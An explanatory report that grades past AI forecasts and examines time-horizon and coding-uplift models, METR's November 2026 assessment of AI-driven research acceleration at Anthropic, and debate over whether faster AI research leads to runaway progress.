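Ruthenis based the forecast on the view that models can solve only problems whose solutions appear in their training data, plus close variations on them. In this view, people overestimate how well models generalise because they don't know what the training data contains. Ruthenis expected agents to fail on long projects, which lead them far from anything they have memorised, and observed that software agents broke down once a codebase became complex. Ruthenis argued that METR's tasks hid this weakness because their environments were unusually tidy. Ruthenis also took the elaborate scaffolds of the time as evidence against the models, reasoning that if they had any real capacity to act on their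 own, AutoGPT, a simple agent program from early 2023, would have revealed it.

It is too early to judge the predictions about the 2030s, but those about coding have done badly. Agents still run into trouble in complex codebases, but when they wrote a compiler this happened at 100,000 lines, and their proof of Fermat's Last Theorem grew to 13 million lines. Scaffolds turned out to matter a great deal, because the proof succeeded only after Anthropic changed how its agents shared their work. The claim about verification has held up better, since agents remain weak at research judgment. However, they have made progress on freelance projects, most of which no program can check, and this counts against a strict version of the claim.

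Ruthenis also said that AI solving mathematics might invalidate the other predictions. In March 2025, AI seemed unlikely to do this. It still hasn't, but it has come much closer than Ruthenis expected. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came in November 2026.

A LessWrong user bet Daniel Kokotajlo that time horizons would level off before eight hours. The user already expected to lose when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at a little under five hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, and horizons reached a work week in November, so the user almost certainly lost.

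The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and writes that agents proved unreliable. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, which could hold true even if agents learn to complete months-long software projects. Predictions that a technology will miss a very high bar within a year or two are usually right, so a good record on them is weak evidence of how fast the gap is closing.

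One forecast of a slowdown has not yet been resolved. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It also gave a median forecast of three years until AGI, so expecting a slowdown doesn't necessarily mean expecting a long wait for AGI.

### Forecasts of rapid progress

The AI 2027 scenario contains dozens of checkable predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked those about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they calculated a pace, which is 1 if events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed at the start of 2027, about 21 months after its publication, would happen about 32 months after publication, in late 2027.

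Benchmark scores lowered the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted, but its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Respondents to a survey about 2025 made similar mistakes. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

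The grade depends on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the original forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the AI Futures Project's published graph, which contained an error. The grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, while averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75%. They were grading their own work, although they chose the less flattering figure.

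With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. AI 2027 therefore predicted progress that was too fast, but so far by only months.

Ryan Greenblatt's August 2025 update has proved accurate. He estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, though he did not offer this as a prediction for 2026. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's revised suite. Doubling that every 135 days gives about 40 hours by 20 November 2026, which matches the work week that The Information reported.

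Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour best horizon by the end of the year was too cautious, and in March she wrote that it already looked much too conservative. Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in METR's suite. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could make tasks hard enough to measure that. The new guess may have been too high, because a horizon of 40 hours in late November that doubled every 3.6 months would reach only about 52 hours by New Year.

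Cotra also suggested that the step from tasks that take weeks to tasks that take months might be easier than it looks. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always has to be divided. Most large software projects might therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some of them managing the work and keeping records.

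She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. Anthropic's compiler project fits both parts of her argument, since the agents easily divided the failing tests among themselves but needed Carlini to split up the job of compiling Linux.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

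If large projects are made up of smaller ones, there may be no particular horizon at which agents can replace a company's programmers. This became a practical problem for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of the reasons were measurements, such as METR's new suite and a shorter doubling time. Another was that Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, though no measurement could show which requirement was right. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the forecast date about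 six months earlier.

In August the group added two other methods, one of which uses the revenue of AI companies. The method they preferred uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at these companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u today and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, and the part above 1 doubles every D months, the wait in months is

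D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for the present uplift, 20 for an Automated Coder and 5 months for the doubling time. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads from August 2026 to May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Input changed | Arrival of an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
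| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 for an Automated Coder | September 2028 |

The choice of target affects the predicted date much less than it did in the forecasts based on horizons. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic's two requirements for a superhuman coder's horizon gave dates about two years apart.

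The weak point is now the present uplift, which is hard to measure. METR's second experiment with open-source developers found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, probably an underestimate. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, the average answer was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would from having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. It judges that very unlikely.

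METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey. Its review of the company's February risk report criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately. Thomas Kwa (2026), also at METR, instead estimated the effect of coding agents from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used this figure in several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

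The growth rate of uplift may be more trustworthy than its level, if staff have always exaggerated by about the same amount. Answers to Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would be a doubling about every two months. The later survey followed an unusually strong model, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo estimated five months because he also gave some weight to Lifland's and Greenblatt's impressions that uplift was growing more slowly.

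Each forecaster then weighted the three methods and added further considerations. Their August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

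Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are only about two years apart, but Lifland gives a 10% chance that an Automated Coder still won't exist in late 2070. A long stall would therefore be consistent with his forecast but hardly with Kokotajlo's.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These forecasts held up for less than three months. On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

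The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

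Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it.

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding them takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't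 change, output grows with the square root of the work, so tripling the output takes nine times as much work.

Cotra first estimated 4 to 9 for this step, then raised her estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar uplift of about 12, but the surveys' record is a reason not to rely on the agreement. Both numbers are far above Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2, although his covers only coding and applies to AI companies in general.

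In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This is consistent with the figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They estimated that this is five months ahead of AI 2027, the scenario they had recently described as too fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the probability of this much acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

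They now forecast a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company that had one would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. These are some of the methods they used:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgment | July or September 2027 |
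| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending researchers' self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Running the full model and keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All of the methods depend heavily on data from one company, so they aren't independent, and they agree better than independent forecasts usually would. The February date is the least convincing, because it comes from the few simulated runs in which something very unlikely under the model had happened. The date moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. The group published within five days of METR's assessment and warned that there might be errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

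### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The most serious objection is that Anthropic may only have caught up. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that didn't reason. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), pointed out that this jump came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no jump in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025, which is visible even in public data.

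Each company's progress has therefore sped up once, roughly twofold. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, because agents were still poor in 2024. Nostalgebraist questions whether Anthropic's had a different cause, since Anthropic might simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later. METR found that the acceleration shrinks to a factor of 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which fits this explanation. METR suggests two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

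METR's finding about compute doesn't answer the objection, because a company can benefit from a better training method without increasing its compute any faster. METR also accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It claims that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now, a year later, but its reasons are redacted, so readers have to decide how much to trust investigators who saw the data and were themselves uncertain.

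A larger model could also produce a temporary jump, which brings future progress forward without making later progress faster. Earlier in 2026, Todd considered this one of the likelier explanations for the strong results of Claude Mythos Preview, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Anthropic's index supported this explanation at the time. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above it.

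Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that the internal models in METR's data rule this out. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so METR's estimate also surprised well-informed people outside the AI Futures Project.

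There is good evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic, at least on tasks with clear answers, but weaker evidence that AI caused most of it. A forecast for 2027 that depends on the 80% figure should have a wider range than the headlines reported.

### Whether faster research would find a missing method

Even if sceptics are right that long projects need a new method, AI could speed up the search for it. Ruthenis guessed in March 2025 that few insights remained and that finding them would take 5 to 15 years, which means 2030–2040. If research really has gone twice as fast since October 2025 and continues to do so, the range becomes about 2028–2033. This calculation is rough, because progress on well-specified tasks may be a poor guide to how fast people find new ideas.

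In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to be able to do all of AI research much sooner than he previously thought. He separately considers whether progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. He traces a loop in which better models provide more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better models.

Davidson was most surprised by how much labour a moderate improvement in the models had added. He is less sure how much extra labour helps when compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster. Some economists expect it to help very little, but the doubling at Anthropic, if AI caused it, refutes the strongest form of their view. Compute could still limit progress later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Some methods may also show their value only in very large training runs, so researchers couldn't discover them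 through experiments that use little compute. He thinks a given amount of research effort now yields slightly more progress than he had believed. He concludes that runaway acceleration has become more likely but is far from inevitable, and he is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project. He estimates that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without runaway acceleration.

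The search for something like continual learning could run into the compute limit early. A researcher can test an idea for updating weights on a small model in an afternoon, and agents can run hundreds of such tests. But a method meant to help an agent in its tenth week on a project eventually has to be tested on projects that long, with a model good enough to attempt them. More research labour doesn't reduce the compute those longer tests need.

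Research judgment could be the other limit. If half of a researcher's time goes into deciding what to try and understanding the results, and agents make the other half ten times as fast, the work takes 55% of the original time, a speedup of 1.8 times. If judgment takes only a fifth of the time, the speedup is 3.6 times. Agents have also been weakest at judgment, and OpenAI's researchers still do nearly all of the high-level planning.

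Agents can help find the method that would let them complete a months-long project alone, even if they can't yet complete one. Researchers can keep choosing the direction and give agents the experiments, most of which take days and produce a numerical result. Today's agents are already good at that kind of work.
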